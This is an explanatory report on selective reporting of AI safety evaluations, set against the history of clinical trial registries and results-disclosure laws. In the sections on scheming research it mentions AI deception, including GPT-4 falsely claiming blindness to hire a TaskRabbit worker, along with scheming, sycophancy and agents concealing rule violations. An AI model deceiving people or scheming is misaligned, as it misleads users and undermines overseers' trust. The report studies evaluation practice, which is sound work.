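# Registries, registered reports and mandated disclosure as remedies for selective AI safety reporting

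## What is selective reporting of AI safety tests, and what are the proposed remedies?

Selective reporting means publishing some studies, outcomes or analyses and not others because of what they showed. In AI safety it mostly concerns evaluations, structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Regulators, journalists and customers use published evaluations to judge whether a model is safe enough to use, but few of them can see which other tests the same people ran. A model looks safer than it is when the unpublished results were the worrying ones, and more dangerous when they were the unremarkable ones.

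Reformers have proposed four remedies, most of which were first tried in medicine and psychology. Researchers can commit to a plan before testing, journals can accept studies before anyone knows the results, a public registry can list every test begun, and legislators can require developers to disclose what they found.

### Who tests AI models, and what they stand to gain

An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks or questions, records its responses and scores them by a rule. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can find a security hole in a program. Others measure propensity, the model's tendency to attempt something, such as misleading a user, whether or not the attempt would succeed. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule.

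Developers test their own models before release and publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. They also control the data, logs and model access needed for deep testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that this lets developers largely decide what to assess, who runs the tests and what to release. They usually have a commercial interest in reporting reassuring results, but a test that reveals a dangerous hacking ability can also help them commercially by showing that the model is capable.

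*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how this interest works, from interviews with ten people at organisations that build models. One, at a for-profit developer, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another thought companies left out their environmental impact because they did not want to look bad. The paper also graded the detail of 186 release reports and 248 later sources from 0 to 3. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the sampling, because a release report scored zero on every topic it skipped, while outside studies were selected for having evaluated one of the topics. The paper covers social impacts such as bias and emissions, so it is a guess that tests for catastrophic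 risk follow the same pattern.

Government institutes are a second group of testers. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release. UK AISI argues that outside testers gain legitimacy from having no conflict of interest, including in choosing which risks to test for, but it considers the science too young to certify a system as safe. Institutes still have interests of their own. They have a reason to stay on good terms with developers if they test by invitation, and a reason to find dangers if they exist because ministers fear AI.

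Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, also run safety tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. Those with more access worked under confidential contracts, and developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) infers that an evaluator hoping for future work may soften its findings.

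The terms for outside evaluators have improved at some companies since September 2026. The developer Anthropic has started to give a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged. Evaluators still do not fully control what is published. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its top-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up rival developers.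 Withholding evidence for that reason is not selective reporting as defined here, because it does not depend on whether the result was good or bad news. Readers who see only the redacted version have to trust that this was the reason, although METR did have the right to disclose that the redactions existed.

Academics and independent researchers face different pressures. Surprising findings bring publications and press coverage, and finding that a model plots against its makers is more surprising than finding that it does not. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe commercial models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which may discourage them from publishing the most damaging results.

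### Selection of studies, outcomes and analyses

The simplest form of selective reporting is omitting a whole study. A developer might leave a suite of tests out of the system card because it dislikes the result, or an academic might find that a model behaves well and never write the paper. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, gives a smaller example, in which a paper reports results from GPT-4 without mentioning that the researchers also ran Claude and Gemini. Readers can't question these omissions because they don't know the other work exists.

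Researchers can also select outcomes within a study they publish. A test of an AI agent might record how often the agent broke a rule, concealed the violation, and stopped when told to. The researchers can then lead with whichever figure suits them. This is called outcome switching if they had planned to use a different main measure.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how much room there can be for selective reporting. Gringras ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold (software that wraps a model and manages its work), and scored 60,112 responses. One scaffold split each question into parts, passed these to separate calls of the model and combined the answers. On identical questions testing sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, that scaffold lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 percentage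 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Gringras reported both results, but someone could have reported only the first to argue that scaffolds are dangerous, or only the second to argue that they are helpful.

Selective choice of analyses is harder to spot because the study and the outcome stay the same and only the treatment of the data changes. Gringras used a second AI model to judge whether responses were safe. Using a simpler method, which looks for keywords that suggest a refusal, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Vaccaro gives a more extreme example involving anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number that someone has just mentioned. She simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment, varying factors such as the model, the system prompt and the handling of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to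 strongly positive. By picking among these versions, a researcher could have concluded that models anchor much as people do, do not anchor at all, or do the reverse.

Some of Vaccaro's variations change the design rather than the analysis, but in AI research there is little practical difference between the two. An extra run with human subjects means recruiting and paying more people, while an extra run with a model takes seconds and costs pennies, so a tester can redo the whole experiment about as easily as the statistics. Even an honest researcher can go wrong this way. If they see an odd result, suspect the scoring rule, fix it and stop once the numbers look sensible, their choice of analysis has depended on the result.

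### Twenty suites and two misleading reports

A small calculation shows why selection matters even when every published number is true. Suppose that a model has nothing wrong with it and that testers run twenty suites on it. Each suite has a 10% chance of giving an alarming result by luck alone, and luck in one suite has no bearing on luck in the others. The chance that all twenty come up clean is 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 12%. The chance of at least one alarm is therefore

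1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

So a harmless model sets off at least one alarm about 88% of the time, and two alarms on average.

Suppose 2 of a developer's 20 test suites raise an alarm, and the developer publishes only the other 18. A reader who believes that only 18 were run sees a perfect record, which even a harmless model would achieve only about 15% of the time, and is more reassured than the testing warrants. The developer's conclusion is right in this case, but the report would have looked much the same if the model had failed 8 suites and the developer had published the other 12.

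A critic with the same twenty results publishes only one, an alarm. Readers see an alarm from a test with only a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm and reasonably worry, but they would worry less if they knew about the other nineteen results.

Readers can tell that both reports are selective only if they know that twenty tests were run. Chance alone would produce two alarms in twenty tests on average, but it would produce five or more only about 4% of the time. The full count can therefore support either the developer or the critic, depending on how many alarms there were.

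Tests in real suites often share questions or scoring methods, so their false alarms tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one is lower than 88%. The same is true of twenty outcomes within one study, or twenty ways of scoring one set of responses, which overlap even more. The chance of at least one false alarm is still above 10% unless the tests all succeed and fail together, so readers need to know how many attempts were made.

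### A complaint in each direction

Carro, Burnell and colleagues make the complaint about reassuring results in *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for planning and reporting evaluations. They looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found "very limited information" on whether the developer had tested the model on other benchmarks and left them out of the card. The cards also gave little reason for including particular benchmarks beyond their popularity. Carro and colleagues list several ways a developer could exploit this, such as comparing its model with rivals only where the comparison is flattering. They conclude that outsiders cannot know whether the published results are representative.

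This complaint about missing information does not establish that any developer hid a bad result, and "very limited" is a weaker claim than "none".

The opposite complaint concerns research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its makers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by twelve researchers at UK AISI, compares this literature with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. It mostly criticizes weak methods: too few control conditions, unclear theory, and language that credits models with beliefs and intentions. It also objects to the selective use of anecdotes, arguing that many papers give proper statistics but then dwell on cherry-picked examples.

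Their best-known case comes from the system card for GPT-4, which describes the model trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) and falsely claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest that motivated reasoning and groupthink are ongoing risks, because most safety researchers are sincerely worried about AI and many of the papers come from a small set of overlapping authors.

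The ape research closely parallels the twenty suites. Observers wrote down the most impressive things they saw, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without asking how often such a pair of signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. The full record showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

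One defence of the scheming studies is that a single clear case is enough to show that a model can deceive someone, however many uneventful runs went unreported. Researchers on one of the criticised studies described their result as an existence proof of this kind. Summerfield and colleagues answer that without replication nobody can tell a stable tendency from a fluke. Both points seem right. Selective reporting does little harm to the claim that a behaviour is possible but a great deal to claims about how often it happens, and problems arise when readers cite evidence of possibility as evidence of frequency. Summerfield and colleagues do not deny that models may scheme, and they say that not all their criticisms apply to every paper. They also do not identify any unpublished, uneventful studies. Like Carro and colleagues, they can point out that cases are reported without the total number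 of runs, which is about as much as an outsider can do.

### The four remedies

Pre-registration means recording a time-stamped plan for a study before its results are known. Readers can compare the plan with the report, so pre-registration mainly addresses selective reporting of outcomes and analyses. Gringras calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, and according to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues do not require it.

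A registered report is a paper that a journal reviews and accepts in principle before the results exist. The journal therefore cannot reject it for dull results, which is meant to reduce selective publication of studies. The reviewed plan also limits later changes to the chosen outcomes and analyses.

A registry is a public list with an entry for every study or evaluation begun, whatever its result. It is meant to address the selection of studies by showing how many were begun, which is twenty in the example above. The best-known model is medicine's ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000 and, according to Vaccaro, now holds over half a million entries.

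A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give test results to the public or to a regulator. It is meant for developers who would otherwise withhold unwelcome studies or outcomes. Its effectiveness depends on which tests the law covers and who receives the results. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both impose duties on developers of the most capable models.

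## Did registering clinical trials in advance make the published evidence more reliable?

Medicine has required researchers to register clinical trials for about twenty years, and that experience is probably the best guide to what a registry of AI evaluations could achieve. Registration seems to have helped. Fewer trials with unwelcome results stay hidden than in the 1990s, and companies' own trials overstate their drugs' benefits less. But researchers still often change which outcome they report, and it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from registration, because several other things changed in the same years.

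### How hidden antidepressant trials led to registration

In 1997 the US Congress ordered a public registry of clinical trials, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000. It was first meant to help people with serious or life-threatening conditions find trials to join (Kirillova 2012, *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*). The law covered few trials, and registrations lagged.

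Registration took on a second purpose, guarding against selective reporting, after a scandal over antidepressants. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud over paroxetine (Paxil). The suit alleged that the company had run at least five trials of the drug in children and adolescents, published only one, and concealed results suggesting that the drug did not work in young people and might raise their risk of suicidal thoughts. GlaxoSmithKline settled within three months, paying $2.5 million and agreeing to post its trial results online.

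Besides paroxetine, Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018) name three drugs for neurological or psychiatric conditions whose unfavourable data became public only through legal proceedings, in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*. The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. About a third of the trials had never appeared in a journal, although all but one of those with favourable results had, as Ioannidis (2008) recounts in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*.

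In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials starting from 1 July 2005, and researchers with older trials had until September 2005 to register them. Registrations then rose by 73% in five months, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022). In 2007, Congress required registration for nearly all trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the first, small-scale phase. It also required sponsors to post their results, which many have been slow to do.

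### What an entry contains

An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov lists the trial's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, locations, and primary and secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the measure that decides whether the treatment worked, such as the number of deaths within five years, and secondary outcomes are supporting measures. The entry therefore also serves as a brief pre-registration, which readers can use to detect trials that were never published and published trials whose outcomes were switched.

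Registry entries do much less to limit the choice of analysis. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) points out that the registry does not require a full analysis plan and that few entries contain one. Two teams could register the same outcome but handle data from patients who drop out in different ways, which is sometimes enough to change the result.

Journal editors want a trial registered before the first patient enrols, while US law allows up to 21 days afterward. Researchers can edit an entry at any time. The registry keeps every version but displays the latest, so readers have to check the entry's history to find the original plan.

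### Trials that companies would rather not publish

To find out whether registration made hidden trials public, researchers need a list of trials that does not depend on the journals or the registry, such as the one in the FDA's files. A company seeking approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its middle- and late-stage trials, and the agency publishes its reviews. The FDA counts a trial as positive when the drug beat the comparison on the primary outcome by more than chance would readily explain.

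Zou and colleagues compared these files with journal publications for 142 trials, which supported 37 neurological and psychiatric drugs approved between 2005 and 2014. The 2007 law applied to the later trials but not the earlier ones. All 107 positive trials were published. Of the 29 earlier trials that were not positive, 10 were never published and another 7 were published with a misleading interpretation. Only 6 of the later trials were not positive, and all 6 were published, one with a misleading interpretation.

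The later group contains only six such trials. If companies had kept publishing them at the old rate of 19 in 29, there would still have been about an 8% chance of all six being published, since (19/29)⁶ ≈ 0.08. Zou and colleagues report a statistically stronger result, but their calculation gives the later rate no margin of error because every trial in that group was published. Their sample also leaves out drugs that never won approval. Non-publication may be more common for those drugs, since a company that abandons a drug after bad trials has little reason to write them up.

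Turner and colleagues used the same method on 30 trials of four newer antidepressants and compared them with the 74 older trials. Among trials that the FDA did not judge positive, companies published results that agreed with the FDA's verdict for only 4 of the 37 older trials (11%), compared with 7 of the 15 newer ones (47%). Journal articles overstated the older drugs' average benefit by 0.10 standard deviations, a unit based on how much patients' scores vary, and the newer drugs' benefit by 0.05. With a stricter choice of doses, the newer figure falls to about zero.

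Turner and colleagues list registry numbers for 22 of the 30 newer trials. All 22 reached a journal in some form, while six of the eight trials without a number never did. This difference is weaker evidence for registration than it looks, because five of the six missing trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, and a decision or two by its developers could account for most of it. A company that intends to suppress a trial also has a reason not to register it.

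Two registered trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, show that registration does not prevent selective reporting. The FDA concluded that neither trial found a significant benefit. The published paper combined the two trials, used a different method of handling patients who had dropped out, and led with a significant result. The separate results for each trial began on the fifth page of the results section.

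The two studies share some evidence, since three of the four drugs Turner and colleagues studied are also in Zou and colleagues' sample. Both examined whether drugs worked, but not their side effects. Side effects are the closer parallel to AI safety tests, and there is less reason to trust the reporting of them. Turner and colleagues had earlier found that reports of serious adverse events in the older antidepressant trials were often incomplete.

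### Fewer successes in large heart trials

Detecting selective reporting of outcomes requires a different test. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They chose large trials because these usually get published, so unpublished trials could not explain much of the result. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

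Before 2000, researchers could measure many outcomes and present whichever came out best as the main result. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome. Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If those researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

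Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the change they found. Their definition of registration adds to the doubt, because it includes any trial entered before publication, even if the trial was already under way. Going by the start years they list, 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Registering midway could still have held researchers to an outcome before they saw the results. But the trials' own protocols may have mattered more, and so may supervision by the institute, which was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. Routine heart care had also improved, which makes it harder to show a benefit from any added treatment.

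Decker and Ottaviani compared drug trials registered in advance with those registered after they had started, rather than comparing one era with another. They examined the p-values for the primary outcomes of 4,810 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as striking if the drug made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 5%. Without selection, the number of results should change smoothly across that threshold. Among trials registered after they had started, results that were just significant were 54% more common than results that just missed significance. Among trials registered in advance, there was no significant jump.

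The contrast held up when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials run by the same sponsor, which makes it less likely that the explanation is simply that honest sponsors register earlier. But it was statistically weaker in that comparison, and it shrank when they included results further from the significance threshold. Their data are also incomplete, because only about a tenth of eligible trials posted an exact p-value, and sponsors seem to choose when to post one. Dechartres, Bond and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov for completed superiority randomized controlled trials*, found that 60% of results were significant when the sponsor had posted a p-value or a treatment effect estimate. When the sponsor had posted neither, they calculated the p-value where they could, and only 37% were significant.

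### Trials paid for by rival companies

Selection can make a drug look worse as well as better, depending on who pays for the trial. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, measured this using trials that compared the same two drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth alone funded 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

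In trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial, about half the average difference in effectiveness between drugs in the same trial. Differences in dose, trial length or type of patient explained almost none of this effect. Oostrom attributes most of it to unpublished trials, because adding an estimate of the missing results reduced the effect by between half and nine-tenths, depending on the assumptions.

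The advantage of sponsorship was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 afterwards, a fall not easily explained by chance. It disappeared in registered trials, though that comparison is less certain. Oostrom concludes that registration may reduce sponsors' bias but does not claim to have separated its effect from that of other moves towards openness.

### Late entries, vague entries and switched outcomes

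A registry can limit researchers' choice of which outcome to report only if they register early, state the outcome clearly and keep to it, and many do not. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* checked 559 published trials against the registries. Four had no entry, 92 had an entry made after the trial ended, and 74 had an entry with no clear primary outcome. Of the remaining 389 trials, 130 changed a primary outcome between the entry and the paper. The other 259, or 46% of all the trials, had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended and did not change it.

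Other samples show similar rates of outcome switching. BITSS's *Can the existence of a registry help us deal with hidden findings?* describes a 2009 check by Mathieu and four colleagues of 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. Many of the registered trials had switched outcomes, usually in favour of a statistically significant result. A 2015 review, *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, found a typical rate of 31% across the studies it covered, with wide variation. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 26.7% of its sample of gastroenterology and liver trials published from 2017 to 2021. The samples differ too much to show a trend, but there is no sign that the problem has gone away.

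*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether journals would correct discrepancies between trials' plans and their published reports when someone pointed them out. It compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with their protocols, or with their registry entries when no pre-trial protocol was available. Fifty-eight trials had discrepancies that called for a correction. Together, the papers included 365 new outcomes that were not identified as new.

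Many of the 58 trials had problems only in secondary outcomes. Reporting of primary outcomes was better, with 13 of the 67 trials leaving one out. Changing an outcome can be justified, for example when a measure proves impractical after a trial starts. COMPare counted a change as correct reporting if the paper declared it, and the project itself added two outcomes to its original plan and disclosed them.

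The team sent a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published most of its letters, after an average of 150 days. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and explain any change, but some editors disagreed with this standard. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, and editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if it leaves the main results unaffected.

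Goldacre and colleagues could do this work only because the researchers had recorded their plans. Registration let anyone detect outcome switching by spending between one and seven hours on a trial, but it did not make journals do these checks, and few ordinary readers will do them.

### How much credit registration deserves

Before-and-after studies cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other events at the time. The suit against GlaxoSmithKline, the editors' rule, the 2007 law and several critical papers on antidepressants all came within about four years, and each gave companies a reason to be more open. Turner and colleagues think the policy changes played a major role but accept that lawsuits and publicity might have brought substantial improvement anyway.

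The timing is also hard to interpret because Oostrom sorts trials by year of publication, and a registered trial typically took four years to get from the registry to a journal. Many papers published soon after 2005 therefore came from trials that began before the rule. The advantage of sponsorship faded gradually, which could reflect either the slow spread of registration or a slow change in what researchers thought acceptable.

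Comparing registered with unregistered trials from the same years has a different weakness, because people who register on time may be more careful in general. In Decker and Ottaviani's data, for instance, their trials were more likely to have an independent monitoring committee, though adjusting for this did not shrink the difference between the two groups.

Some studies have found no benefit. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009) compared registered and unregistered trials of cancer drugs, and registration alone did not seem to reduce the bias towards favourable findings. However, the drugs were approved between 2000 and 2005, before the editors' rule could have had much effect. Decker and Ottaviani cite a result that is harder to dismiss. Fang, Gordon and Humphreys (2015) found no evidence that the rule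 affected publication bias.

Registration probably helped bring hidden trials into print, as the FDA's files and the sponsorship data both suggest. Its effect on the choice of outcomes is less certain. Decker and Ottaviani's result is encouraging, but a switching rate of around 30% among registered trials means that many researchers do not feel bound by their entries. No study has measured how much of the improvement is due to registration alone.

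### Why researchers registered at all

ClinicalTrials.gov had been open for more than four years when the editors made their announcement, but most researchers still weren't using it. From 2005, an unregistered trial risked exclusion from the journals where researchers most wanted to publish. Companies also wanted to publish in those journals because their sales staff cite published trials when promoting drugs to doctors, as Oostrom notes.

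Drug regulators had even more power over companies. The FDA receives the plan for a trial before the trial begins, and a company that wants approval has to hand over the results, favourable or not, so it cannot easily hide a trial from the agency or switch the outcome being measured. The 2007 law added fines of up to $10,000 a day for late registration and allowed the government to withhold research funding.

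*Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture* found that the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 34% of papers in journals that required registration and 58% in journals that did not. The samples were small, and the stricter journals may attract better researchers. Some journals still accept unregistered trials, including 50 of the 362 gastroenterology and liver trials from 2017 to 2021. AI developers publish system cards on their own websites, so they do not need an editor's consent. A registry of AI evaluations would therefore need backing from some other body that can withhold something developers want, such as a contract or permission to sell.

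## Did laws requiring trial results to be posted get them posted?

Readers can learn from a registry entry that a trial took place, but not what it found. The United States and the European Union therefore require the organisers of many drug trials to post their results on a public registry, usually within a year. These laws have partly worked. Between 70% and 78% of the trials that US law covers now have posted results, up from 64% in 2019. But organisers often post late, and most studies on the US registry fall outside the law. Public pressure and reminders seem to have increased posting at least as much as the threat of fines, which the FDA has not imposed.

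### What US law requires

The US requirement to post trial results comes from the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA), which also made registration compulsory for most drug and device trials. It covers "applicable clinical trials", which are broadly trials that give people an FDA-regulated drug, biological product or medical device and have some connection to the US. The Act excludes phase 1 drug trials, feasibility studies of devices and studies that only observe patients. According to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, it probably also excludes trials of surgical techniques and talking treatments.

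The sponsor, meaning the person or organisation in charge of the trial, must submit summary results to ClinicalTrials.gov in a standard table format within one year of the primary completion date. This is the date when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome from the last participant. The deadline stays the same even if researchers go on following patients for years. Publishing a journal article does not meet this requirement. Sponsors can delay posting if the FDA has not yet approved the product or the new use they are testing, and they can ask for more time for a good reason.

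For ten years it was hard to say who was breaking the law, because people disagreed about which trials it covered. A regulation known as the Final Rule set clear criteria when it took effect on 18 January 2017, and the first results under it were due a year later. Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2021) explain in *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* that a federal court ruling in February 2020 extended the duty to post results to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017.

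When results seem to be missing, the FDA first sends a preliminary notice asking the sponsor to correct the problem voluntarily. If that fails, it can send a formal Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to act. After that it can impose a fine of up to $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2,200 sponsors* (2026). A year of fines at that rate would total about $5.5 million. The government can also go to court.

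### How many sponsors complied

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre made the most careful count in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (*The Lancet*, 2020). They identified 4,209 trials with results due under the Final Rule by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 (41%) and late for another 964, a total of 64%. They had submitted none for the other 1,523.

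Some of those trials had only just become due, so the 64% probably understates how many eventually reported. The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 days more than the law allows. The on-time rate had stopped improving by July 2018. Two earlier studies found that only 22% and 38% of trials had reported, but both included trials that the law did not cover, so they are a poor guide to how much the Final Rule helped.

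Newer figures are higher. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) cites an April 2025 count in which 20,039 of 25,691 trials (78%) had reported results. The count comes from the FDAAA TrialsTracker, a website where the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford lists overdue trials and their sponsors. In a 2026 analysis, the FDA found no results for 29.6% of the trials it considered very likely to be covered by the law, so about 70% had results.

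The two figures probably differ because they describe different sets of trials. The FDA contacted sponsors about just over 3,000 trials, which suggests that it had examined roughly 10,000, far fewer than the tracker did. The FDA did not disclose what period its review covered, according to King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*. The Bennett Institute has to infer which trials the law covers because the registry's staff do not publish that information.

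On either figure, the share of covered trials with results has risen since 2019. Part of the rise may be because sponsors of older trials have had more time to submit late results. It is less clear whether sponsors are reporting on time more often. Malički and colleagues describe the 78% as having reported within a year, but the tracker has a separate category for late reports, and that figure may include them.

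### Carelessness or concealment

We can't tell from these counts whether the missing results are less favourable than the posted ones. If sponsors neglect good and bad results equally often, the public record is incomplete but not biased. Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, suggested in April 2026 that some sponsors were deliberately withholding unfavourable results. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, a post on an FDA law blog, Wicks and Clissold (2026) accept that this may happen occasionally, but say that in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover, confusion about who is responsible, and sponsors that no longer exist.

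DeVito and colleagues' data offer some support for both carelessness and concealment as explanations. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate of any group, 31%, which looks more like carelessness because government agencies have no drug sales to protect. But companies' overdue trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. Concealment could explain this, but so could companies closing or abandoning the drug.

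### Warnings without fines

DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019 if it had enforced the rule strictly. They found no record of a fine or any other enforcement action under the rule. An FDA official had told them in 2018 that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance and would focus on riskier or more important trials and on repeat offenders.

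The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021. By July 2026, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* table of notices listed eight notices and no fines. For six of them, it lists a response letter dated three to ten months after the notice. Sponsors risk a fine if they don't act within 30 days, although their results may have arrived before the letters. Wicks and Clissold count another 232 preliminary notices between 2013 and April 2026.

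Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) defend this approach in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Robert Califf is a former FDA commissioner, and his co-authors worked at the agency. They write that notices have been very effective for the trials that received them, and worry that focusing too much on FDA enforcement distracts from what universities and companies should do themselves. They also point out that the FDA has confidential information about trials, so a trial that looks overdue to outsiders may not be covered by the law.

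Even so, few sponsors receive a notice. The FDA sent 232 preliminary notices in thirteen years, while more than 3,000 trials appeared to be missing results in March 2026. A sponsor that ignored the deadline could reasonably expect to go unpunished.

The FDA has become somewhat more active since then. None of the dated notices in its table is from 2025, but on 30 March 2026 it sent reminders about those 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers. A reminder is a milder step than even a preliminary notice. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). It has also begun to publish its preliminary notices, after a petition from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines. However, it refused the group's request for fines, according to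 Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

### Trials outside the law

FDAAA does not require most registered studies to post results, so even full compliance could leave those results unposted. Califf and colleagues cite a preliminary FDA analysis in which fewer than 15% of registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to be covered.

In October 2020, Keestra and colleagues looked at trials on ClinicalTrials.gov sponsored by the thirty UK universities with the most funding from Britain's Medical Research Council. Of 1,634 trials that had finished at least 13 months earlier, 26 had posted results on time, 140 had posted them late, and 1,468 (90%) had posted nothing. Yet the team identified only four breaches of US law, three among the 1,468 trials without results and one involving late results.

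That number is probably too low, because the team's data on legal breaches left out the trials from 2007 to 2017 that the court had just brought under the law. Some of the 1,468 results may have been public, in journals or on the European register, and Keestra and colleagues could not tell how far the two registries overlapped. But the World Health Organization recommends posting the main results of every trial within 12 months on the registry where the researchers registered it, and the universities did very badly by that standard.

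Malički and colleagues found similarly narrow coverage in the US. They followed 1,091 trials affiliated with seven Californian universities, with primary completion dates between 2014 and 2017. US law required results from only 92 of them (8%), and the universities were responsible for only two of those 92 that were overdue. Across all 1,091 trials, only 46% had results on the registry, and 19% had published no results of any kind within five years. An AI disclosure law could have the same weakness if it covered only a few kinds of evaluation, because every developer could comply while most results stayed private.

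### Two sets of European rules

The EU's older rules gave sponsors of drug trials 12 months after completion to post results on the EU Clinical Trials Register, with a final compliance date of 21 December 2016. In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) checked 7,274 trials with results due and found that 49.5% had complied.

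A new law, the Clinical Trials Regulation, took effect in 2022 and introduced a registry called CTIS. Sponsors must now submit a scientific summary of the results and a summary for lay readers. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) maintains the registry, and each country's regulator supervises the trials on its territory, according to EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026). National regulators can punish sponsors who break the law. Maximum fines vary by country and reach €250,000 in Belgium, according to RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public*.

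The first figures under the new law were no better than the old ones. Till Bruckner, founder of the campaign group TranspariMED, led a study of the first 234 trials with results due on CTIS. In May 2026, he reported in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* that sponsors had posted results on time for 116 trials and late for another 20. They had posted no substantive results for the remaining 98 (42%).

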